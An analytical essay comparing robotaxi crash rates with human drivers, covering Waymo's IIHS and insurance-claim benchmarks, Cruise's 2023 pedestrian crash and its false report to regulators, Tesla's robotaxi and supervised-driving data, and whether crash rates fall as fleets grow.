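If San Francisco really had the same mix of crashes as Los Angeles, its human rate would be about 2.9 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 47% lower than that. With Phoenix's mix, Waymo's rate would be 65% lower than the human rate. Phoenix's police also record smaller crashes, because Arizona's damage threshold is $300 and California's is $1,000. For injury crashes alone, which the missing reports don't affect, the IIHS figures for San Francisco are 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers. Waymo's figure is 76% lower, but it is based on only five crashes.

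### How much the sorting matters

The IIHS result depends on which incidents the researchers counted. Driverless Waymos were in 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would have given the cars 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the police-reported human rate. The researchers considered only 25 of the 372 clearly police-reportable and another 39 possibly so. Counting only the 25 would have put the cars' crash rate 88% below the human rate.

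Counting every incident would be unreasonable, because many of these were trivial. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the collisions it reports, each vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph. Few people would call the police about a bump like that. Teoh and colleagues included the 39 doubtful cases to avoid favouring Waymo.

Police involvement is a rough check on this count. The federal reports mention the police in 68% of the incidents that the researchers judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that their count was somewhat high. But the last group was so large that the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 incidents, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Their errors in the two directions therefore seem to have roughly cancelled out.

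As another check, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the crash descriptions and apply a written version of the same test. Under the same restrictions as IIHS, the model classified 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in proportion, the reduction would be about 61% instead of 68%, a fairly small change given how heavily the method relies on judgement.

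Jang also found a weakness that affects any study of this kind. Companies write the descriptions, and they often leave out facts that appear elsewhere in the same report. Among crashes where another field named a police force, 46% had descriptions that didn't mention it and that the model classified as not reportable. The figure for airbag deployments was 18%. Teoh and colleagues avoided the problem with airbags by counting every crash with an airbag deployment recorded in the federal data.

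The study is independent of Waymo in its funding and its choice of crashes. But two of its three researchers had previously worked with Waymo and Cruise employees on Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues' *RAVE checklist* (2025), a set of recommendations for studies like this one. This is no reason to distrust the result, but it does mean that the two teams share ideas about what makes a comparison fair. Their agreement on method is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

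### Two benchmarks for San Francisco

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first and 47% below the second. Scanlon and colleagues' 2023 paper gives two intermediate figures, which show where most of the difference between the benchmarks comes from.

| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Per million miles | How far Waymo's 0.67 is below it |
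|---|---|---|
| IIHS: the whole urban area, 2022 to 2024, as police recorded | 1.27 | 47% |
| Scanlon and colleagues: San Francisco County, 2022, as police recorded | 3.98 | 83% |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.82 | 88% |
| Waymo's current benchmark, also reweighted to where its cars drive | 6.71 | 90% |

The choice of area matters most, as it roughly triples the benchmark. The Census Bureau's San Francisco urban area includes Oakland and other places across the bay. In 2022 the county had about 10% of the surface-street miles in the IIHS area but about 30% of the vehicles in injury crashes. The rest of the area had about 1.1 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, compared with nearly 4 in the county. These shares are approximate because the two studies define roads and vehicles slightly differently.

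Correcting for unreported crashes then raises the benchmark by 46%. Reweighting accounts for most or all of the last 15%, though Waymo has also updated its data since 2022.

During the years that IIHS studied, Waymo's driverless service in the region was mostly limited to the city. The benchmark for the whole urban area therefore greatly underestimates how many people human drivers would have hurt on the same streets. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They chose urban areas because these are easy to define consistently, and because county figures without freeways would have required extra assumptions. Their choice is sensible for a method that regulators could apply quickly in many cities, and it gives a cautious estimate.

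The 47% reduction is too low, however, because it comes from comparing two different kinds of crash. Waymo's 0.67 includes every crash in which someone alleged even a minor injury. IIHS usually left out crashes in which someone complained of pain and then went home, since people seldom report those to the police. When IIHS applied its own definition to both Waymo and human drivers, it got the 76% reduction. Waymo's 0.67 also covers miles up to June 2026, whereas the human figure of 1.27 stops in 2024.

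Waymo's benchmark is better for comparing its cars with human drivers on the same streets, but its figure of 6.71 depends on a national estimate of unreported crashes that may not fit San Francisco. Scanlon and colleagues recommend presenting results with and without the correction for unreported crashes, as upper and lower bounds. Without it, the reweighted benchmark would be about 4.6, and Waymo's rate would be 85% below that. The reduction in airbag crashes, which needs no correction, is 84%. A reduction of 85% to 90% in San Francisco is therefore credible. The right benchmark should fall as Waymo's cars drive more in the suburbs.

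### San Francisco's ride-hail drivers

Neither benchmark represents human ride-hail drivers, the people whom robotaxis most directly replace. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute tried to fill this gap with a study of ride-hail driving in San Francisco. Its *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that public national data cannot give a crash rate suited to that kind of driving. The study used vehicle recordings and insurance information covering 5.6 million miles, mostly by ride-hail drivers, and estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles.

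That is several times higher than any rate based on police files, because it includes minor bumps. The closest figure for Waymo is 7.4 per million miles, which counts all 372 of its driverless incidents in the IIHS data. By this comparison, the robotaxis appear to have had 89% fewer crashes per mile. But Scanlon and colleagues could not tell how small a bump the Michigan team had counted, and more than half of Waymo's miles in the IIHS study were in Phoenix. The comparison doesn't support the claim that robotaxis crash more than professional drivers, but it is too rough to show how much less they crash.

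A second early study, Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), was less favorable to the industry. It compared human ride-hail drivers, automated cars with a safety driver and driverless cars in San Francisco, and found crash rates ranging from 14.1 to 63.9 per million miles across the groups. It also found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, and that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles in the pilot studied, so newer figures are a much better guide to its cars today.

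### Insurance claims

Insurance claims can be used instead of police records to compare crashes. Swiss Re and Waymo counted third-party liability claims, which other people make against whoever they hold responsible for a crash. They compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers, adjusted to the postal areas where Waymo's cars drove. An early version of the study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims against Waymo and no injury claims.

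The larger study covered 25.3 million miles and found nine property damage claims and two injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). The reported reductions of 88% and 92% imply that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25. The margins of error are wide, at roughly 77% to 95% fewer property damage claims and 71% to 99% fewer injury claims, but even the low ends are large reductions, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the results.

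Liability claims reflect fault more closely than crash rates do. If someone runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi, the claim would normally be against that driver, not Waymo. The reduction in property damage claims is larger than the 68% reduction in crashes that IIHS found, possibly because Waymo's cars avoid causing crashes more reliably than they avoid being hit.

The evidence also has weaknesses. Waymo employees helped write the study, some claims arrive long after the crash, and a company may settle or contest a claim differently from an ordinary driver. People may also be more willing to claim against a rich company than an individual, which would make Waymo look worse. The study covers less than a tenth of the distance Waymo's cars have now driven, and the company's safety page lists no newer one.

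### Empty cars

Jang measured how much empty cars lower the injury figures across all companies' driverless fleets, using crashes that involved a clear injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Someone was hurt in 65.6% of these crashes among human drivers and 28.1% among driverless cars, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When the driverless car had someone aboard, its share rose to 43.8% and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the original gap.

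This 42% concerns how often a crash injures someone, not how often the cars crash, so it shouldn't be subtracted from Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. A better estimate comes from assuming that all of Waymo's crashes injured people as often as those with someone aboard. The injury rate would then be 1.56 times as high (43.8 ÷ 28.1), or about 1.04 per million miles instead of 0.67, and the reduction would be about 72%. This adjustment is rough, because Jang's sample includes Cruise's cars, and trips with a passenger may differ from trips without one in their roads and times of day.

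Robotaxis seem to crash about as often with passengers as without. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in the federal crash reports had no passenger, and 48% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without one. The two figures cover different years, places and companies, but they would probably be further apart if passengers greatly affected how the cars drove. The 82% reduction in airbag crashes is a better summary of Waymo's driving than the equal reduction for injuries, because it needs no adjustment for empty cars.

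### Freeways and the company's mileage

All of the police-file comparisons leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened in the areas that IIHS studied. Waymo says it has driven only limited miles on freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives human benchmarks for freeways, so that the company can make the comparison once its cars have driven enough freeway miles.

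These benchmarks vary widely. Scanlon and colleagues found 0.7 human-driven vehicles in injury crashes per million freeway miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta. Human drivers in Phoenix have injury crashes much less often on freeways than on the streets where Waymo mostly operates. If Waymo's cars had as many injury crashes per mile on Phoenix's freeways as on its surface streets (0.56 per million miles), their rate would be only about 20% lower than that of human drivers. They may well do better, since freeways have no junctions or pedestrians, but the surface-street results don't show it.

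A more basic objection is that Waymo supplies the mileage. IIHS used the company's figures because nobody else had any, and exaggerated mileage would make every crash rate look lower than it is. But human drivers would have 64 crashes in about 16 million miles, so if Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the company would have had to report three times its real mileage to produce the IIHS result. To produce its current injury figures, it would have had to report more than five times its real mileage.

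Waymo's figures for regulators are also consistent with those it publishes. Its remote-assistance counts for California imply that its cars drove about 33 million miles there in the third quarter of 2026. Its safety page implies a little under 30 million miles a quarter in the state in the first half of the year, if California's share of the miles stayed the same. The figures given to regulators also come from Waymo, but misleading a regulator is riskier than exaggerating on a website.

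The crash reports also come from Waymo, which could make its cars look safer by failing to report crashes. Cruise had to accept a consent order from NHTSA after it failed to report the 2023 pedestrian crash fully. But to explain an 82% reduction, Waymo would have had to conceal more than 350 crashes with an airbag deployment, which would be difficult because many would have involved another driver, an insurer or the police.

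### The older finding about dusk and turns

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated or driver-assistance systems with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in California. According to Jang's summary, the automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most of the matched situations. But their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as frequent when turning.

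These results are weak evidence about today's robotaxis. The 2,100 crashes included both driverless cars and supervised systems. If a distracted driver lets a Level 2 car hit something at dusk, the study counts the crash against automation, although a robotaxi uses different sensors and software and has no driver to distract. The study also lacked mileage data, so it could estimate relative odds within matched situations but not crashes per mile. The data on automated vehicles came from company reports that included very minor contacts, while the data on human drivers came from police files.

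Newer evidence, by contrast, suggests that driverless cars handle turns well. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically turning left in front of oncoming traffic, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large, depending on how Jang selected the crashes. Part of the difference could come from errors by the language model that classified the crashes, because the federal data don't record this type directly. But Waymo's 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions would be hard to achieve if its cars were bad at turning.

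The finding about dawn and dusk is harder to check. IIHS grouped both with daylight, and Waymo's public files give its miles by place but not by time of day. If Waymo released its mileage by hour, researchers could at least see whether its cars crash more often per mile at dusk than at noon.

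## Whether one company's record carries over to others

Nearly all the strong evidence about driverless cars concerns Waymo, largely because Waymo publishes how far its cars drive. Most of its competitors release little or nothing, and they don't have to tell the regulator how many cars they run, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Without mileage, nobody can calculate a fleet's crash rate. A fleet with 24 crashes has 12 per million miles if it has driven two million miles, but 2.4 if it has driven ten million.

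Insurers have to estimate a newcomer's crash rate anyway. Jang, in the paper on insurance pricing, describes the usual method, which takes a weighted average:

*Z* × (the newcomer's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the average rate of the group)

Here *Z* = *w* ÷ (*w* + *K*), and *w* is the newcomer's mileage. If the members of the group hardly differ, *K* is large, and Waymo's record is a good guide to a company that has barely started. The more they differ, the smaller *K* is, and the sooner the newcomer's own crashes count for more than anyone else's. With a *K* of 10 million miles, for example, a company that had driven two million would have its own record weighted at one sixth. Jang applies the method to cities, but it works the same way for companies. Cruise has more public data to test it on than any other American robotaxi company except Waymo.

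### The end of Cruise

Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, started driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for them in June 2022. On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets and paused in front of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and drove off. The Cruise car also hit her and then stopped.

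The car then dragged the woman about 20 feet, which caused most of the trouble. According to Cruise, the software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact. It also failed to detect that she was underneath the car, so it pulled over towards the side of the road, as a robotaxi often should after a collision.

According to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. In those briefings, staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed it. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Managers were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact, and they showed reporters a clip that ended before the Cruise car reached the woman. They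 did tell the city's police, fire and transport departments about the dragging that same day.

Cruise also left it out of the written report to NHTSA, although the form called for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave the agency the full video that afternoon but did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reported. Its chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

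The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise meant to mislead them. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The company agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that spares it prosecution if it keeps the terms for three years. Companies sometimes accept such deals to avoid a trial, but the admission is still stronger evidence than the law firm's conclusion, because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators.

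The case also shows how much the crash data depend on the honesty of the companies that supply them. Under a separate settlement, Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and reviewed its earlier crash reports. According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise found that four of them lacked necessary details about what the driving system had done. The settlement also required Cruise to report its mileage (Tesla North's *NHTSA Slaps $1.5 Million Fine on Cruise for Crash Reporting Failure* (2024)). NHTSA does not ask this of other companies.

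### How often Cruise's cars crashed

One terrible crash is weak evidence of how often a fleet crashes. Chen and Shladover's early study of San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, gives separate figures for each group.

| Group | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Test cars with a safety driver | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 |
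| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 0.46 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 0.27 | 17 | 63.9 |

Going by these figures, Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often as Waymo's. Comparing either company with Uber is harder. Robotaxi companies had to report every contact, however slight, whereas an Uber driver may not report a scraped bumper. On the other hand, the driverless cars drove more at night, when there was less traffic.

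The table probably overstates Cruise's crash rate, because it seems to leave out some of the company's miles. It lists about 0.73 million driverless miles up to August 2023, but by then Cruise had already published results for its first million. Cruise claimed 65% fewer crashes in those million miles than the University of Michigan's estimate for human ride-hail drivers, which was 64.9 per million miles. That implies about 23 crashes for Cruise. Chen and Shladover suspect that the university's estimate was too high, partly because its researchers may have counted some crashes twice.

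The federal reports suggest a similar figure. Teoh and colleagues had 112 driverless Cruise incidents in their sample for IIHS, and the law firm's report gives the company's mileage as just over five million. That is about 22 incidents per million miles, roughly three times Waymo's 7.4. If some of those miles had a safety driver aboard, the true driverless rate was higher.

Cruise's incidents were also more often serious. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of them (50 of 141) might have been worth reporting to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's (89 of 488). A company that left out trivial bumps would also have a higher share, but Cruise's rate per mile was higher too. Its driverless cars had 41 of the 50 more serious crashes in five million miles, or about 8 per million miles, compared with 1.28 for Waymo overall and 1.56 for Waymo in San Francisco.

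The IIHS benchmark for human drivers around San Francisco is 2.40, but it covers the whole urban area. Injury crashes are about three times as common per mile in the city itself, so the benchmark for the streets where Cruise drove may be 7 or 8. Cruise's cars therefore seem to have crashed about as often as human drivers in the same places, while Waymo's crashed far less. The comparison is rough because it uses a round mileage figure from Cruise and assumes that minor crashes follow the same pattern as injury crashes. Even so, a gap of about five to one between two companies in one city, in much the same period, is good evidence that *K* is small, so Waymo's record is a poor substitute for a competitor's own.

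### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, with a human monitor in each car. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter very critical of the company. By September the cars were also carrying riders in Dallas. Unlike Waymo and Zoox, Tesla still could not sell driverless rides in California. In October NHTSA estimated the fleet at 1,000 cars, counting both the Model Y and the newer Cybercab.

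Tesla's robotaxi crash count has risen quickly. In February, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* counted 14 from federal reports. Motorhead counts 43 in the same source up to the end of September, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The count of 24 may be slightly low. Motorhead dates the first driverless crash to May, but Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report that Tesla filed in March about a crash between a stationary Model Y and an SUV, with the driver listed as "None".

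The mileage is much less certain than the number of crashes. According to TechSpot, Tesla told investors in 2025 that its Austin fleet had covered about 250,000 miles, when it had reported four crashes. For the driverless cars, Motorhead gives "nearly 2 million miles" through the end of September but names no source. If that figure is right, the 24 crashes amount to about 12 per million miles, though allowing for chance, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 8 to 18.

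Waymo's rate of 7.4 dates from before the reporting rule narrowed in June 2025. Tesla's driverless crashes all came after the change, which should make its rate look better. Tesla's driverless cars would have needed to drive about 3.2 million miles to match Waymo's rate. So Tesla's robotaxis probably crash more often than Waymo's, though a better mileage figure could change that conclusion.

The evidence does not support the newsletter's headline that Tesla's robotaxis are less safe than people, because many of these crashes are too minor for a human driver to report to the police. IIHS found that only 22% of earlier robotaxi incidents were police-reportable. At that share, Tesla would have about 2.6 police-reportable crashes per million miles, below the 4.06 for human drivers in the IIHS study. Tesla's rate would be above the human one if more than a third of its crashes were police-reportable.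 The true share should be higher than 22% under the narrower reporting rule, but nobody has published it.

Motorhead also emphasizes that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But the fleet was growing at the time, and without monthly mileage, the rise may only reflect more driving.

Some of the alarming crash figures look less serious in detail. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, wrote that the Cybercab had crashed eight times as of two months after its launch. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same crashes, four of the eight happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 mph, and the two with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard. Federal data list a September crash of a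 Tesla Model Y in Dallas as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that the car had driven over a pothole at about 29 mph and that one of its two riders later reported seeking medical care.

The crashes with a remote driver are more troubling. Motorhead found five in which a Tesla employee was steering the car remotely, three of them since the monitors started to leave. None of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes such a crash. Remote driving looks risky, because it must account for a tiny share of the fleet's miles, yet it was involved in 5 of 43 crashes. The five crashes only weakly support Motorhead's doubt that Tesla's system really works at Level 4, which requires a car to reach a safe stop without human help. In four of them, the car had already stopped or could not continue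 when the remote driver took over.

Outsiders could not have known this until May 2026. In two of the five reports, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the field for the driver, so only the written description reveals one. Tesla had been the only robotaxi company to withhold every description as confidential, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. When it released the 17 it had filed by then, they showed that most of the crashes were not the system's fault. Tesla had mainly been withholding evidence in its own favour, along with a few incidents that Electrek found concerning.

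NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) cites three videos from social media and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

### Zoox and the Chinese companies

Even less is known about Zoox. It had 53 incidents in the IIHS sample from 2021 to 2024, and 19% were possibly police-reportable, almost the same share as Waymo's. But every incident that Teoh and colleagues could identify as driverless involved Waymo or Cruise, so Zoox's figures describe test cars with a human on board. They are little help in judging its current driverless service, for which it has published little or no mileage.

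Jang's study of crash types compares how often a vehicle hits the car ahead with how often it is hit from behind, which requires no mileage data. For a typical driver, the two happen about equally often. Among the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars other than Waymo's, the robotaxi hit the car ahead only about once for every seven times it was hit from behind. The sample is small, and the true ratio could be anywhere from zero to nearly one for every two. The sample is also mostly Cruise, because the data for those years include hardly any driverless crashes from other companies. The result suggests that a fleet can be good at not hitting the car ahead and still have a mediocre overall crash rate.

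Baidu's Apollo Go could in principle supply a second large body of evidence. Its automated distance, about 240 million miles, is not far below Waymo's total, though some of it may have been driven with a safety driver. But the federal crash reports cover only the United States, so neither Teoh and colleagues nor Jang could include Chinese roads. To do for Apollo Go what IIHS did for Waymo, researchers would need a full list of its crashes, its driverless distance reported separately, and a crash rate for human drivers in the same Chinese cities. They would need the same data for Pony.ai and WeRide, two other large Chinese operators. Even a perfect crash record would not rule out other failures, such as the fleet-wide stoppages that have occurred in China.

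### Why supervising a car is hard

Most drivers will first use automation as a supervised system in their own car, and millions of vehicles already have one. Unlike robotaxis, these systems depend for their safety on a human driver who has almost nothing to do.

Supervising a driver-assistance system gets harder as the software improves. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them, which leaves one crash every 100,000 miles. Engineers then make it ten times as reliable. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year now sees about one mistake a year instead of twelve, comes to trust the car, and catches only 90%, so there is still one crash every 100,000 miles. These numbers are invented, but attention did fall in a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where drivers using a Volvo with such a system were more than twice as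 likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

Paying people to watch does not solve the problem. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a trained operator at the wheel, and the NTSB found she had been looking at her phone. Chen and Shladover's less bleak figures show that test cars with professional safety drivers crashed about as often as Uber's ride-hail drivers. But the cars were still being developed, and nobody knows how many crashes the safety drivers prevented.

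So far, supervised systems have shown little safety benefit of their own. In 2024 IIHS examined Nissan and BMW models and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that features such as automatic emergency braking already prevented. In the institute's earlier research, emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by about half. The difference makes sense because emergency braking backs up a human driver, while a supervised system relies on the human to catch its failures.

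The federal crash reports can't settle whether one company's record carries over to others. Many carmakers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them, while a company whose cars transmit data, as Tesla's do, may hear of it almost at once and so report more. Even Tesla's reports have been unreliable. NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry after the company submitted many of them several months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it says it has fixed. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in the federal records, but redactions limit what anyone can learn about them. A report that the system was "engaged" also does not establish that it caused the crash.

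### Tesla's comparison with the average driver

Tesla advertises that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) have about one ninth as many major collisions as human drivers, according to Motorhead. Several things make that comparison too favorable to Tesla.

Road mix affects how a company's crash rate compares with that of human drivers. In Tesla's October 2026 report, 58% of the miles were on highways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and four on other roads, and do a third of their driving on highways. They would average 3.0 crashes per million miles. A fleet that drove no better but did 58% of its miles on highways would average 2.26 and seem about 25% safer.

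Teslas are also newer than the average car. The results of Swiss Re's study of Waymo imply that drivers of recent models had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general.

Comparisons also depend on which crashes are counted. Tesla's "major" collisions are mainly those in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. Human drivers have 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles by Waymo's benchmark, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes in the IIHS data. A fleet that crashed as often as the average human driver would therefore look 60% safer if its airbag crashes were compared with all police-reported crashes. Counting only airbag crashes for both would still miss most collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which seldom set off an airbag.

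In this example, road mix and newer cars would together produce an apparent advantage of about 40%, well short of ninefold. Some of the rest may be a real benefit, but drivers choose when to switch the system on, probably avoid it where they expect trouble, and take over when it errs. A fairer test would compare the same models on the same kinds of road with the system on and off, and would count crashes just after the driver takes over. Such crashes made up 26 of the 145 test-car crashes in Chen and Shladover's study.

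Motorhead thinks the system's record is getting worse as people use it more in cities. In the first nine months of 2026, airbag crashes in Teslas with a supervised system engaged rose 186% off highways, to 414, and 160% on highways, to 536. Over roughly the same period, the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%. The ratio of off-highway to highway miles therefore rose about 29%, while the same ratio for crashes rose only 10%. The shift toward city driving can't be the main reason for the increase in crashes, much of which may reflect more driving overall.

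Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of the same software. Engineers can use the supervised miles to find where the software fails, but not to measure how often the car would have crashed with nobody to correct it, because drivers who take over in time prevent crashes that would otherwise have been counted.

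## Whether crash rates fall as fleets grow and meet new conditions

Waymo is the only company with enough published miles to test whether robotaxis crash less as they spread. Its cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 and 271 million by June 2026. Over that time they kept their large advantage over human drivers, but their rate of crashes that set off an airbag did not measurably fall. They also made mistakes around school buses, in freeway construction zones and on flooded roads. Some of the school-bus violations came after Waymo had installed a fix.

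### The crash rate since 2023

The best sign of improvement comes from the IIHS study, in which Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymos had 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, while the rate for human drivers fell only from 4.09 to 4.02. Waymo's rate fell in both of its main cities, from 1.53 to 0.96 in Phoenix and from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco, so a shift towards an easier city can't explain the drop. But Waymo had only 16 such crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so although its rate fell by 33%, the true change, allowing for chance, could be anywhere from a 62% fall to a 19% rise.

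Injury crashes fell further, from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles. These rates reflect about six crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024, when the cars drove more than four times as far. If the true rate had stayed the same, there would have been only about a 3% chance of so many of the crashes happening in 2023. Teoh and colleagues compare their overall result, 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, with earlier studies that found 64% and 55% fewer, and infer only that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as it expands.

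Waymo's own figures cover the later period, when the fleet grew most. The company regularly updates the running totals on its safety page, so subtracting each version's totals from the next gives the crashes in between. The first row below uses the version covering 127.2 million miles, a total that CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) dates to September 2025.

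| Period | Driverless miles (millions) | Airbag crashes | Per million miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 127.2 | 39 | 0.31 | 94 | 0.74 |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 | 9 | 0.21 | 28 | 0.64 |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 | 18 | 0.36 | 34 | 0.68 |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 | 14 | 0.28 | 27 | 0.53 |

The counts are approximate because Waymo sometimes reclassifies old crashes. The third row includes all of Atlanta's miles up to March because Waymo did not add the city to its comparison until then.

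The airbag crash rate went from 0.21 to 0.36 to 0.28 per million miles in three consecutive quarters, but luck produces this much variation when crashes are so few. Over all three quarters, from October 2025 to June 2026, the cars had 41 airbag crashes in 144.2 million miles, or 0.28 per million. That is 7% below the earlier rate, but the true change could be anywhere from a 40% drop to a 44% rise. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports a similar rate for an older period, with 13 airbag crashes in Waymo's 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of 2024, or 0.30 per million.

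Injury crashes declined a little more, by 16%, from 0.74 to 0.62 per million miles. The uncertainty range runs from a 38% fall to a 12% rise, so this is weak evidence of improvement. Some injuries in the latest months may also not have reached the company's records yet.

Waymo's page can easily suggest a false trend, because an example in its passage on statistical significance doesn't fit the company's other counts. The example is 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting those from the current total leaves about 46 crashes in the next 200.2 million miles, or 0.23 per million, as if the rate had halved. But Waymo had 39 airbag crashes in its first 127.2 million miles, which would leave only five for the 56 million miles after the example, compared with about 17 at the usual rate.

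The flat airbag rate is consistent with the argument that companies make self-driving cars safer by learning from the miles they drive. Under that argument, gains should come quickly at first and more slowly later, and Waymo's early gains may have come before it had driven enough for anyone to measure them. But nobody can yet show that the fleet's growth since 2024 has made each mile safer.

### Easier streets and changing definitions

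Part of Waymo's apparent progress comes from a change in its benchmark for human drivers. Understanding AI described a "significant improvement" in injury crashes, from 73% fewer than human drivers over the first 21 million miles to 81% fewer over 44 million. Between those two results, in October 2024, Waymo began to weight the benchmark by where its cars drive. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), this raised the human rate of injury crashes by 29% and of airbag crashes by 18%.

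With the new benchmark, the earlier result would have been about 79% instead of 73% (27% ÷ 1.29 is about 21%), so most of the improvement came from the change in benchmark. The change was reasonable, but the two results' original percentages aren't comparable. The reduction in airbag crashes was 84% in the first result and 83% in the second. On the new benchmark, the first would have been about 86%, so the cars' advantage shrank slightly, though there were too few crashes to conclude much from this.

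In the same release, Waymo started counting injuries of unknown severity, after outside readers contacted the company about its data. This added a few crashes to its own total, so the two changes had opposite effects.

Waymo's cars in San Francisco had 0.88 injury crashes per million miles up to September 2025. Over the next nine months they had about 21 in 43.6 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this 45% drop, but the human benchmark for those miles also fell, from 7.91 to about 5.64, presumably because the cars were driving more in quieter places around the bay. Some of the fall in the benchmark may also come from newer police data. Adjusted for the lower benchmark, the improvement is about 23%, which could be due to chance.

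Across all cities, the human benchmark for injury crashes was about 9% lower for the newer miles, which accounts for more than half of the 16% drop in Waymo's rate. Waymo's rate of airbag crashes was 82% below that of human drivers in both September 2025 and June 2026.

Serious injuries are the most encouraging part of the later record. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death by September 2025 and still had three the following June, after another 144 million miles in which human drivers would have had about 28 such crashes. If Waymo's rate had been constant, there would be about a 10% chance that all three fell in the earlier period. Recent crashes still awaiting a police report may also be missing. Waymo included a note about these in the version with data to March 2026, but not in the one with data to December 2025.

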